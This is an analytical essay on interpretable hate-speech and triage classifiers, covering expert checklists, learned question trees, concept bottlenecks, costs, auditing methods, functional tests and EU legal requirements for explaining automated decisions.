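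An algorithm then learns a decision tree from the ten answers and the human labels. xList-Hate is therefore only partly an expert decision procedure, because people wrote the questions but not the rule that combines the answers. Girón and colleagues considered writing a fixed rule by hand, for example by requiring a yes to question 1 or by treating a yes to question 7 or 8 as enough. They rejected this because each dataset follows its own, often unstated, definition of hate speech, and a fixed rule would conflict with some of those definitions.

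That is a good reason for a researcher who wants to score well on several datasets. But a platform has one policy, and its moderators are supposed to apply it even where past labels departed from it, so a rule that adapts to those labels can be a problem for the platform.

Question 1, which most definitions treat as essential, had little influence on the learned trees. Girón and colleagues explain that a yes to dehumanisation or threats usually implies a target, so also asking about the target adds little information. A lawyer would still want the question on the record. Some end points of the tree also contain a nearly even mix of hateful and non-hateful posts. One post was labelled "hateful" because it contained a slur, appeared sincere and used dehumanising language, but only 60% of the training posts at that end point were hateful.

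The researchers compared the checklist with fine-tuning the same language models directly on the labels. They trained on three datasets in turn: Measuring Hate Speech, a broad collection of about 40,000 texts; HateXplain, a set of social media posts; and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested each classifier on the dataset it had learned from and on four others. These are the AUCs for Mistral-24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters:

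| Training data | Checklist, in-domain | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Checklist, out-of-domain | Fine-tuned, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.658 |
| Stormfront | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 0.809 |

The readable structure lowered in-domain performance by 0.07 on the first dataset and 0.09 on the second, but did not lower it on the third. Fine-tuning won 23 of the 24 in-domain comparisons (eight language models on three training sets) and tied the other. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that a classifier trained on many good labels can still do better.

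The fine-tuned score of 0.658 in the out-of-domain test for HateXplain is an outlier, so it exaggerates the checklist's advantage. The other seven fine-tuned models scored between 0.788 and 0.884 in the same test. Fine-tuned Mistral-24B scored 0.524 on one of the four outside datasets, barely better than chance, so something probably went wrong in that training run. Over all 24 out-of-domain comparisons, the checklist won eight and fine-tuning won 16. The checklist won only with the two narrower training sets, and in none of the eight comparisons that used Measuring Hate Speech, the largest.

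Girón and colleagues emphasise a different measure, relative AUC, which divides the score on another dataset by the in-domain score. For Mistral-24B trained on Measuring Hate Speech, average out-of-domain AUC is 107% of the in-domain figure for the checklist (0.897/0.842) and just under 100% for fine-tuning (0.910/0.912). The fine-tuned model was better on both kinds of data, but the checklist appears more robust on this measure because its lower in-domain score makes the denominator smaller. In the most extreme case, the small language model DeBERTa, trained on HateXplain, had an in-domain AUC of 0.149, so it ranked most pairs of posts backwards. Its AUC on the other datasets was 0.288, also far worse than chance, yet its relative AUC was 193%.

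The checklist clearly beats asking the same LLM directly whether a post is hate speech. With Mistral-24B, AUC on HateXplain rose from 0.625 with the direct prompt to 0.802 with the checklist, even though the trees were trained only on other datasets. Some of this gain may have come from the labelled data and worked examples, which the direct prompt lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate questions contributed.

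Some of the measured loss of accuracy may also come from mistakes in the labels. Girón and colleagues argue that the checklist doesn't learn annotators' mistakes. As an example of a clear error, they give a post with a racial slur that annotators had labelled as not hateful. But the slur appears in a spelling that Black speakers often use for one another, and the annotators may have read it that way. Someone has to settle such cases before counting them for or against the checklist.

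### A procedure written entirely by hand

Girón and colleagues didn't test a fixed rule, so their results don't show how much accuracy or speed would be lost if experts wrote the tree as well. Ludwig and Altmann came closer to testing this in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*. They work at ZITiS, a German government agency for security technology, and entered a competition to sort German tweets into four classes: calls to overthrow the government, other agitation against the democratic order, legitimate criticism, and none of these. They divided the task by hand into questions about hostility to state institutions, calls for violence against state actors, and other anti-state acts or propaganda, which an LLM answered in sequence.

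This approach reached an F1 of at most 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a prompt with only the class definitions. Prompts with added labelled examples reached up to 0.57, and the competition winner scored 0.71. The gap to the winner is approximate because Ludwig and Altmann report their own scores on 200 held-out training posts, with equal numbers from each class.

Part of the gap may come from how annotators labeled the posts. The definition counts a post as subversive only if it supports overthrowing the government by force. But among the posts that every model got wrong, annotators had given that label to one that urged family and friends to vote nationalist, and to others that demanded Chancellor Merkel's departure without clearly calling for force. A procedure that follows the definition loses points on such posts, while a classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn the annotators'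 looser standard and score higher.

### Learning the questions too

ACT takes the opposite approach and learns both the questions and the tree. It starts each node with a question that contains no information about the task: "does it belong to the positive class?" An LLM answers this for every training text, which splits the texts into a yes group and a no group. The algorithm then measures how well the split separates the labels, using Gini impurity:

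Gini = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of texts in the group with label k. A group with only one label has an impurity of 0, and a group split evenly between two labels has an impurity of 0.5. The impurity of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose 100 patients describe their symptoms, 50 with tuberculosis and 50 with an allergy. The answer to "Does the patient mention coughing up blood?" is yes for 20 descriptions, 18 of them from tuberculosis patients. That group's impurity is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The other 80 descriptions include 32 from tuberculosis patients, so their impurity is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. The split's score is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.42. If the answer to a question about fatigue is yes for 36 tuberculosis patients and 24 allergy patients, that split's score is 0.47, so the algorithm selects the question about blood,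 which has the lower score.

ACT can't test every possible question the way a conventional tree tests every column and cut-off. Instead, it shows an LLM up to 50 correctly sorted and 50 wrongly sorted texts from each group and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. A program called TextGrad uses this feedback to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rewrites, ACT keeps the version with the lowest impurity and repeats the process within each group. In one run on real data, the first question had an impurity of 0.495. A question about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever lowered this to 0.470, and one about coughing blood alone lowered it to 0.468. To keep the questions readable, the instructions ban vague words and allow at most two uses of "and" or "or".

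Grari and colleagues tested trees of three or four levels on five tasks, most with 600 training texts. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Task | RuleFit | ACT, average of four LLMs | ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini | Better of BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis | 80.2 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| Spam | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 96.8 | 93.4 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
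| Bank customers who leave | 63.0 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| Film reviews | 75.2 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 92.7 |

Averaged across the four LLMs, the accuracy lost to readability is zero on film reviews, half a percentage point on spam and 17.5 points on the tuberculosis descriptions. The choice of LLM matters a great deal. With the full GPT-4.1, a three-level tree reached 81.8% on tuberculosis, still well short of BERT.

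RuleFit probably does well on the tuberculosis task because patients list their symptoms in similar phrases, so the presence of a word is nearly the same as the presence of a symptom. But a person can read and follow its rules without learning why they make sense. For example, one rule tests whether the weight of the word "nasal" is at most 0.238. A word-based tree for spam has the same problem, because it splits on words such as "our" and "any".

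A tree can be accurate and readable yet leave the whole judgement to the LLM. Grari and colleagues' LLMs averaged 94.1% accuracy on film reviews when asked directly for the answer, so a tree can do well there just by asking whether the review is positive.

For tuberculosis, ACT found seven symptoms, five of which also appear in medical sources: coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes and fatigue. It added shortness of breath and severe pain, and missed chest pain, headache, sweating and loss of appetite. Grari and colleagues regard this as strong alignment. But the data contained only tuberculosis and allergic sinusitis, so the algorithm looked for whatever separates those two. A doctor writing a screening procedure would also think of pneumonia and lung cancer, which can make people cough up blood too. The tree wasn't trained to distinguish these from tuberculosis, and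 its accuracy on the test set can't show whether it does.

### Concept bottlenecks

xList-Hate belongs to a wider family called concept bottleneck models. Such a model first scores a text on a list of concepts that people understand and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Anything about the text that the concepts don't capture is lost before the final step.

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, used adjectives as the concepts. Social scientists supplied more than 100 of them, such as "degrading", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". The program prompts an LLM to answer whether each adjective describes the text and records the probability that the reply begins with "yes". A small neural network turns these probabilities into a label.

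Over five datasets of hate speech, trolling and replies to hate speech, the model's macro-F1 averaged 0.685, compared with 0.713 for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned language model that reads the full text. The adjective-based model scored slightly higher on two datasets but much lower, at 0.630 against 0.746, on one that sorts replies to hate speech by type, such as humour, facts or questions. One would expect the bottleneck to hurt accuracy there, since an adjective is a poor way to record that a sentence is a question. When 15 colleagues of the researchers rated the adjectives behind individual predictions, they judged 62% relevant for replies that gave facts but only 25% for replies that asked a question.

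Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues exaggerate when they call the model fully transparent. The network has about 76,000 weights, and the importance it gives to each adjective depends on the scores of all the others. Its explanations list the adjectives with the highest adjusted scores but don't show whether each one raised or lowered the probability of the label. "Exclusionary" was among the top ten for all three examples they print, one of hate speech, one of counter-speech and one neutral. These lists are much like feature attribution, except that they score adjectives instead of words from the text.

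A more readable version would have lost little accuracy. The researchers also ran logistic regression, which multiplies each adjective's score by a fixed weight and adds the results, and its macro-F1 averaged 0.670. On two of the five datasets, five learning methods applied to the same adjective scores came within 0.03 of one another. A simple final step did nearly as well as a complex one on those two datasets, as expected from the rule of thumb for Rashomon sets.

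Other researchers have had LLMs propose the concepts, which saves the experts' time but can give poor results. Grari and colleagues had LLMs list the relevant concepts and mark each text for them, then used a small decision tree to classify the text from those marks. This method classified 58.1% of film reviews correctly, compared with 94.1% when the same LLMs worked without concepts. The list of concepts left out most of the information the LLMs could draw from the reviews.

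Learned concepts lack the authority of expert-written ones, even when they predict well. A moderator can trace a written question about dehumanisation to a policy that someone approved and can be asked to defend. A question that an algorithm kept because it lowered impurity has no such source, and it may reflect a habit of the annotators, as with the posts about voting nationalist. Experts can read the learned questions and remove the bad ones, which they can't do with a neural network's weights, but they must do this before anyone can cite the questions as reasons.

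### What ten calls cost

On a single graphics processor, Mistral-24B took 1.24 seconds to answer all ten xList-Hate questions about one post, so a million posts would take about two weeks. Girón and colleagues point out that answering the questions for the whole of Measuring Hate Speech took 13.5 hours, while fine-tuning the same model took almost 30. But fine-tuning happens once, while the checklist needs ten calls for every new post. The 16 hours saved at the start are enough to run the checklist on about 47,000 posts.

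ACT needs fewer questions, about three per patient for a four-level tree on the tuberculosis task, but they must be asked in sequence because each answer determines the next question. xList-Hate can send all ten of its questions at once. The adjective model needs more than 100 queries per text, although each requires only the first word of a reply.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured costs for single calls. He compared three fine-tuned encoders (small language models such as BERT that read a text and output a label directly) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he prompted to name the label. The costs are for a million texts, at prices from January 2026:

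| Task | Best encoder, macro-F1 | Best prompted LLM, macro-F1 | Encoders, cost | Prompted LLMs, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.948 | 0.965 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Short sentiment phrases | 0.944 | 0.944 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics | 0.946 | 0.914 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.994 | 0.988 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The encoders were at least as accurate as the LLMs on three of the four tasks, and mostly between 25 and 250 times cheaper. They typically answered in 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 1.4 seconds for the LLMs.

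A checklist multiplies the LLM's cost because it needs several prompts for each text. Suppose it uses ten prompts of 400 tokens each, including the explanation and examples, and each answer takes 30 tokens. At the GPT-4o prices in the study ($2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), one text costs 1.3 cents and a million cost $13,000. A clinic with 1,000 messages a day would pay $13 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of a nurse. A platform with 100 billion posts a quarter would pay $1.3 billion, compared with about $1 million for an encoder. The platform could run an encoder on everything and use the checklist only for posts that the encoder flags. Every removal would then have a trace, but there would be no explanation of why the encoder let the other posts through.

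Valdes Gonzalez's figures exclude the cost of labelling the encoders' training data, which ranged from 25,000 to 560,000 texts. At ten cents a label, the 120,000 labels for the news task would cost $12,000. The encoder would recover that cost after about 45 million texts if it replaced a single GPT-4o call per text, and after fewer than one million if it replaced a ten-call checklist costing $13,000 per million texts.

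He also tested each encoder only on data from the source it was trained on. In the xList-Hate experiments, BERT's AUC fell from 0.869 on Measuring Hate Speech to an average of 0.742 on the other datasets, where the Mistral-24B checklist reached 0.897. The classifiers that need the least compute may therefore lose much of their accuracy when the posts or the labelling standard change.

### Are the cheaper models easier to audit?

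Valdes Gonzalez argues that fine-tuned encoders are also easier to audit than prompted LLMs, for three reasons. A company can store an encoder's exact weights and settings, so it can reproduce old decisions and restore earlier versions, whereas an LLM's provider may change the model without notice. An encoder gives a probability for every label, which the company can check against actual error rates. Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can explain an encoder's decisions, while an LLM can only generate a justification that may be unrelated to how it reached the label.

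The first two reasons are sound, but they apply only to LLMs that a company can reach solely through a provider's service, not to LLMs in general. A company can download an open LLM, keep a fixed copy and read its probabilities, as both Girón and colleagues and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues did.

The third reason is weak because SHAP and integrated gradients can give identical scores to classifiers that follow different rules, and researchers can also apply SHAP to an LLM. Valdes Gonzalez compared encoders with LLMs that output only a label. Unlike an encoder, a checklist with separate calls produces ten answers that an auditor can dispute one by one and a tree that anyone can rerun.

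A company could combine the two by training an encoder to answer each question in the readable tree. At about $10 per million texts each, ten encoders would cost around $100 per million texts. Training them would require labelled answers to every question, which can be scarce, as Zufall and colleagues found with incitement to hatred. Valdes Gonzalez suggests using LLMs to produce training labels. This would ease the shortage, but the encoders would also learn the LLMs' mistakes about what each question means.

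## What can an auditor verify, and what reasons does the law require?

An auditor can fully check the rules that an expert decision procedure uses to turn answers about a text into a label, because those rules have a limited number of possible inputs. The answers come from reading the text, which could contain anything people might write, so an auditor can only test that step on a sample.

### Listing every set of answers

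Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible answer profiles, as Girón and colleagues note about their hate-speech checklist. A short program can print the label for every profile in less than a second. The auditor then looks for:

- gaps, where a profile gets no label;
- conflicts, where a profile gets two labels;
- unreachable labels, which no profile produces;
- reversals, where a more serious answer produces a more lenient label, for example when changing "incites violence" from no to yes saves a post from removal.

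Platform policies suit this treatment. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms write them to leave frontline reviewers as little room as possible for personal judgement.

Suppose a platform wants to remove any post that targets a protected group and either dehumanizes the group or incites violence. Someone turns this policy into a tree but puts the wrong label at one end point:

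1. Does the post target a protected group? If not, keep it.
2. Does it dehumanize the group?
3. Does it incite violence? If the answer to question 2 was no, remove the post for a yes and keep it for a no. If the answer to question 2 was yes, keep the post for a yes and remove it for a no.

Three questions have eight profiles, which a person can check by hand:

| Targets a group | Dehumanizes | Incites violence | The tree's label | The policy's label |
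|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Remove | Remove |
| Yes | Yes | No | Remove | Remove |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Keep** | **Remove** |

Every profile has exactly one label and both labels occur, so the tree has no gaps, conflicts or unreachable labels. To find reversals, the auditor compares the four pairs of rows that differ only in the answer about violence. In the last pair, adding incitement to a dehumanizing post changes the label from "remove" to "keep". A test on real posts could easily miss this reversal. If one post in 10,000 fits the last row, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 90% chance of containing none.

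The same check reveals larger faults in the four suicide-risk rules that Roy and colleagues wrote. Their six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 profiles. Read literally, the rules label one profile "attempt", one "behavior", 14 "ideation" and one "indication". The other 47 match no rule. Some are unlikely to occur, such as an intention to act without any thought of suicide, but others describe people in serious danger.

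Trees can have such faults too. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) require every input to follow exactly one path, and at least one input to be able to follow each path. They cite published trees that break these conditions, some with paths that no input can follow and others with dead ends.

An auditor of the ten-question checklist would compare 512 pairs of profiles to check for reversals on the question about calling on others to attack a group. This check is especially useful because an algorithm learned the tree from labelled posts, and the standard algorithm doesn't prevent reversals. Girón and colleagues required each end point to hold at least 1% of the training data, so the tree has at most 100 end points for its 1,024 profiles. The tree may therefore assign labels to combinations of answers that never occurred in training.

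An auditor can also use the list to find mistakes in reading. The checklist's first question is whether a text targets anyone because of a protected characteristic, and the second is whether it is derogatory towards someone because of such a characteristic. A no to the first contradicts a yes to the second, so an auditor can search past traces for this combination and know, without rereading the posts, that each matching trace contains at least one wrong answer.

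An auditor cannot make such a list for a classifier that reads the text directly or for the language model that answers a procedure's questions. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹³⁴ possible sequences of 30 tokens.

### Irrelevant steps in a trace

The repaired tree removes a post as soon as questions 1 and 2 both get a yes. Consider a post that targets a protected group and incites violence but doesn't dehumanize anyone. Its trace is "yes, no, yes: remove". The trace is accurate, but the answer to question 2 didn't affect the result, since a yes would also have led to removal. If the platform copied the trace into its notice, it would be telling the author that it removed the post partly because the post was not dehumanizing.

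Izza and colleagues call such a step redundant. They find one in a textbook tree of the same shape, which predicts whether someone will read or skip an item in a discussion. The tree tests, in order, whether the item is short, continues an existing thread and has a known author. For a short follow-up by a known author, the thread test is redundant.

To shorten a trace, a program leaves out one answer at a time and checks whether the others still guarantee the label. In the moderation example, the answers to questions 1 and 3 are both needed to guarantee removal, but the program can drop the answer to question 2. The shortened reason is that the post targets a protected group and incites violence. Izza and colleagues prove that shortening a trace this way takes little computing time, even for large trees.

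Reordering the questions doesn't always remove redundancy. If the repaired tree asked about violence before dehumanization, the answer about violence would be redundant for posts that only dehumanize. Izza and colleagues also prove that redundancy can grow with the number of questions. Suppose a tree asks ten questions in turn and flags a post at the first yes. A post whose only yes comes at the tenth question has a trace of ten answers, but the last one alone is enough to flag it. For a post that the tree clears, all ten answers are necessary.

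Between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant steps in published decision trees that researchers had optimised to be small. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe had five tests when two were enough. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. That conclusion is too harsh for a tree with three questions, and their paper also shows how to remove the redundant steps. An auditor should keep the full trace, which shows what the system did, while the person affected needs the shortened version.

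### Checking the answers

To check whether a model answers each question correctly, an auditor needs human answers to those questions as well as human labels for the final decision. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, a random sample of 400 texts is enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Ten questions would need 4,000 human answers. A question about incitement needs a different sample, because if only one post in 1,000 incites violence, 400 random posts will probably include none. The auditor would have to oversample posts where the model answered yes and similarly worded posts where it answered no.

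In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) show why labels for the final decision aren't enough. They tested hate-speech classification with fixed rules, an approach Girón and colleagues had considered but rejected. Under one rule, a text is hateful if it is abusive and targets people because of their identity. Splitting the decision into these questions made a small model called Decider miss more hateful texts. The share it found in HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, fell from 76% to 17%. The trace for each missed text shows which question the model answered with a no. But Paschalides and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which of the model's answers are wrong without human answers to the separate questions.

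Models also answer some questions much more accurately than others. All six models that Paschalides and colleagues tested on these questions identified which group a text referred to with a macro-F1 above 0.92. None exceeded 0.54 at identifying the form of the abuse, such as a threat or dehumanization, although some forms were rare in the data. A notice based on these answers would usually name the right group but could easily give the wrong reason for the removal. The researchers advise against treating the answers as verified reasons for sanctions.

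### Functional tests

An auditor can test how a learned classifier handles specific kinds of text, although the classifier has no separate answers to check. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 29 functional tests for this, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen cover different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants".

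Most cases come from templates, so each protected group appears equally often. Five annotators judged every case, and Röttger and colleagues discarded any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases with clear answers. The scores of two commercial systems from that time show what an average can hide:

| Test | Example | Perspective, correct | SiftNinja, correct |
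|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred | "I hate [group]" | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | A slur that a speaker uses proudly | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Perspective flagged hateful wording even when the sentence negated it. SiftNinja's high score on negated hate is weak evidence that it handles negation, because it seldom flagged texts without slurs, hateful or not.

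Current models do far better. Paschalides and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.976 on HateCheck for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. A small encoder they trained on an ordinary collection of social media comments scored 0.273 on HateCheck, although it had reached about 0.8 on other comments from that collection. Labelling every HateCheck case hateful would score 0.407.

A model that wrongly flagged all 81 HateCheck cases with reclaimed slurs but got everything else right would still have a macro-F1 of 0.974. Auditors should therefore look at the 29 results separately. They should also write new cases, because HateCheck has been public for years and models may have been trained on it.

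The suite also covers only short English texts on which people agree, so it leaves out humour and anything that depends on a conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends it to ten languages but drops the test of reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

An auditor learns more from functional tests of a decision procedure than from the same tests of a classifier. If a classifier flags a sentence that quotes "[group] are scum" to condemn it, the auditor learns only that the classifier fails on quotations. If the ten-question checklist flags the sentence, the auditor can see whether the model wrongly answered that the speaker was sincere, or answered correctly but the tree didn't use the answer. Fixing the first fault means changing the prompt or the model, and fixing the second means changing the tree.

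### Error rates for each group

An auditor should also calculate error rates separately for posts by or about different groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. If 5% of harmless posts mention a particular minority, the classifier could be flagging 21% of those and only 1% of the rest.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined how eight language-model systems handled 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. The posts were split evenly between slurs against women, gay men and Black people, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Overall agreement (kappa) between the systems and the community's majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women and, for nearly every system, worse than chance for the slur against Black people.

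The WildGuard system flagged every reclaimed use. LlamaGuard 3 has a published policy against content that demeans or dehumanizes people. Friendly use within a community does neither, but LlamaGuard 3 often flagged it, which an auditor who read only the policy would not have expected.

These figures probably overstate the systems' errors. The annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the community, while the models' basic prompt gave only the task definition. WildGuard is designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and several of the general-purpose models were old by 2026. But these problems don't easily explain the differences between the three slurs, because the models worked under the same conditions for each.

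### Equally accurate models that disagree

Error rates describe a model's decisions as a group, so an auditor may learn little from them about the decision on a particular post. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed determines some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training texts. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of the best publicly available model. On 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave different labels.

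Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the problem because one dissenting model out of 35 is enough for a text to count as disputed, so the percentage tends to rise as researchers train more models. Two randomly chosen models disagreed about a text 8.3% of the time. On a typical disputed text, about five models disagreed with the other 30, so a majority vote would usually have a clear winner.

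Even so, arbitrary differences in training would decide the outcome for 8.3% of posts, which is a lot. The models disagreed even on some texts where human annotators had been unanimous. The disagreements were also uneven, affecting about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts hostile to women or men. The models were small and not very accurate outside their own training data. The public model they had to match scored between 58% and 68% on such data. More accurate models would have less room to disagree, since two models that are each right 98% of the time can differ on at most 4% of texts when there are two labels.

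This is the same Rashomon effect that makes Rudin hopeful about finding readable models. It also means accuracy alone can't explain why a platform chose the model that removes a particular person's post. An auditor can't detect the problem by inspecting the chosen model, because it appears only when someone trains other models and compares them.

An expert procedure's answers depend on which language model reads the text, even though its rules don't depend on a random seed. In *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, the Annenberg School for Communication gives the example "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation system from Mistral treated the slur as harmful regardless of the positive context, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. The underlying study, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), compared systems across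 125 groups and attributes such disagreements to systematic differences in where the models set the boundary for hate speech.

A procedure with separate questions about slurs and hostility could settle this case. Both kinds of model might agree that the sentence contains a slur and isn't hostile, and the written rule would then determine whether a slur is enough for removal. A single prompt leaves that choice to the model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had several models apply the policy of the social network Bluesky and cite the rules they relied on. For one pair, the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.87 when their decisions agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed. So when the models disagreed, they were often relying on different parts of the policy, not just reading the same rule differently.

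### The case for measured performance

Some researchers think people should demand evidence of accuracy instead of explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did. He argues that diagnostic systems should be judged the same way. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam add that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to justify decisions about individual patients and can create unwarranted confidence. They recommend testing systems thoroughly on varied groups of patients and using explanations mainly to help developers find faults.

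This argument is strong when the correct labels eventually become known. A clinic that screens messages for tuberculosis can later compare the classifier's labels with laboratory results. If an opaque classifier finds more cases than a readable procedure does, without raising more false alarms, insisting on the procedure would leave some patients untreated for the sake of a better explanation.

The argument is weaker for hate speech, because there is no laboratory result to check the label against. A post breaks the policy if it meets the policy's criteria, so the only way to establish the correct label is for someone to apply those criteria. A high accuracy score means that the classifier usually agrees with the people who applied them, but it doesn't provide the reason they would have given.

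Average accuracy also can't justify a single decision. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and is right about 990. It can give all 1,000 authors that statistic, including the ten whose posts broke no rule, and none of them learns what to dispute. An author who learns that the platform removed a post for inciting violence can reply that the post quoted someone else. Measured performance is a good reason to use a system, but the person affected also needs to know how the criteria apply to their case.

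The performance of an expert procedure also needs to be measured, because an author has little reason to accept a "yes" on incitement from a model that is usually wrong about it.

### Publishing the rules

Evasion, a common objection to publishing rules, is a serious problem for a list of banned words, since anyone who reads it can choose another spelling, but it is less serious for questions in ordinary language. Someone who learns that a platform removes posts comparing ethnic groups to animals can avoid removal by not making the comparison, which is what the platform wants. They may also try to hint at it in a way the model misses, but people can do that without seeing the rules, by posting variations and watching which ones stay up.

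Secrecy also gives limited protection against simple tricks. In the original HateCheck tests, Perspective missed 26% of hateful texts with spaces between the letters of a word, as in "k i l l". A platform can publish its questions and the rule that combines the answers while keeping its spam filters and exact prompts private, though auditors would still need access to the prompts.

### The legal duties in the European Union

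Three EU laws give people a right to some explanation of a decision, but they cover different decisions and require different kinds of explanation. They matter most for moderation and triage. A researcher who codes a news report for a conflict database normally makes no decision about the people in the report, so none of these laws requires reasons for the label.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Removing one post may not have a significant enough effect to qualify, but closing an account that someone depends on for income or delaying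 urgent care is more likely to qualify.

On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

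The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, so faithfulness matters legally. The demand for concision favours a shortened trace over a complete one. An operator of a learned classifier could instead report which changes to the text would have altered the result, but this may not be enough if it leaves out the principles behind the decision. A list of word scores is weaker still, because it doesn't identify the rule that the classifier followed.

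A system can fall under Article 22 even if a person approves each label. In case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a triage label that nurses almost always follow could count as an automated decision.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more specific about moderation. Since February 2024, Article 17 has required hosting services in general to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote content or suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of the terms of service. The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why it applies to the content, and how to challenge the decision, and it must be precise enough for the user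 to do so effectively. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt, which reduces the risk of helping spammers.

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to state the facts on which each moderation decision relied, but not to explain a model's internal calculations. A human moderator can therefore review a post that a classifier flagged, decide that it breaks a rule, and give that as the reason, with a note that software detected the post. But if the classifier alone made the decision, a reason that someone composed afterwards doesn't state those facts. Other articles require platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy, and require all but the smallest online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints.

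Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to explanation when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides the same right. The relevant list, Annex III, includes systems for emergency patient triage and for classifying emergency calls, but not ordinary content moderation. A clinic's system for sorting routine messages may also fall outside it.

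The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. Whether a patient can rely on the Article 86 right before December 2027 therefore depends on the final form of the amendment.

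The three approaches can supply different parts of these accounts:

| What the law requires | Expert procedure with separate answers | Learned classifier with a post-hoc explanation | LLM with the whole policy in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied | A shortened trace, but not how the model reached each answer | What changes to the text would alter the result, but not a rule that a person can follow | The policy and what changes would alter the result, but not proof that the model followed the policy |
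| DSA: the ground, the facts and why the ground applies | The rule and the answers that triggered it | A category and influential words; someone else must connect them to the rule | A rule and a written reason, both of which need testing |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The role and the decisive answers | The role, and the main elements if a person made the decision on stated grounds | The role and a stated reason, which may not be what decided the case |

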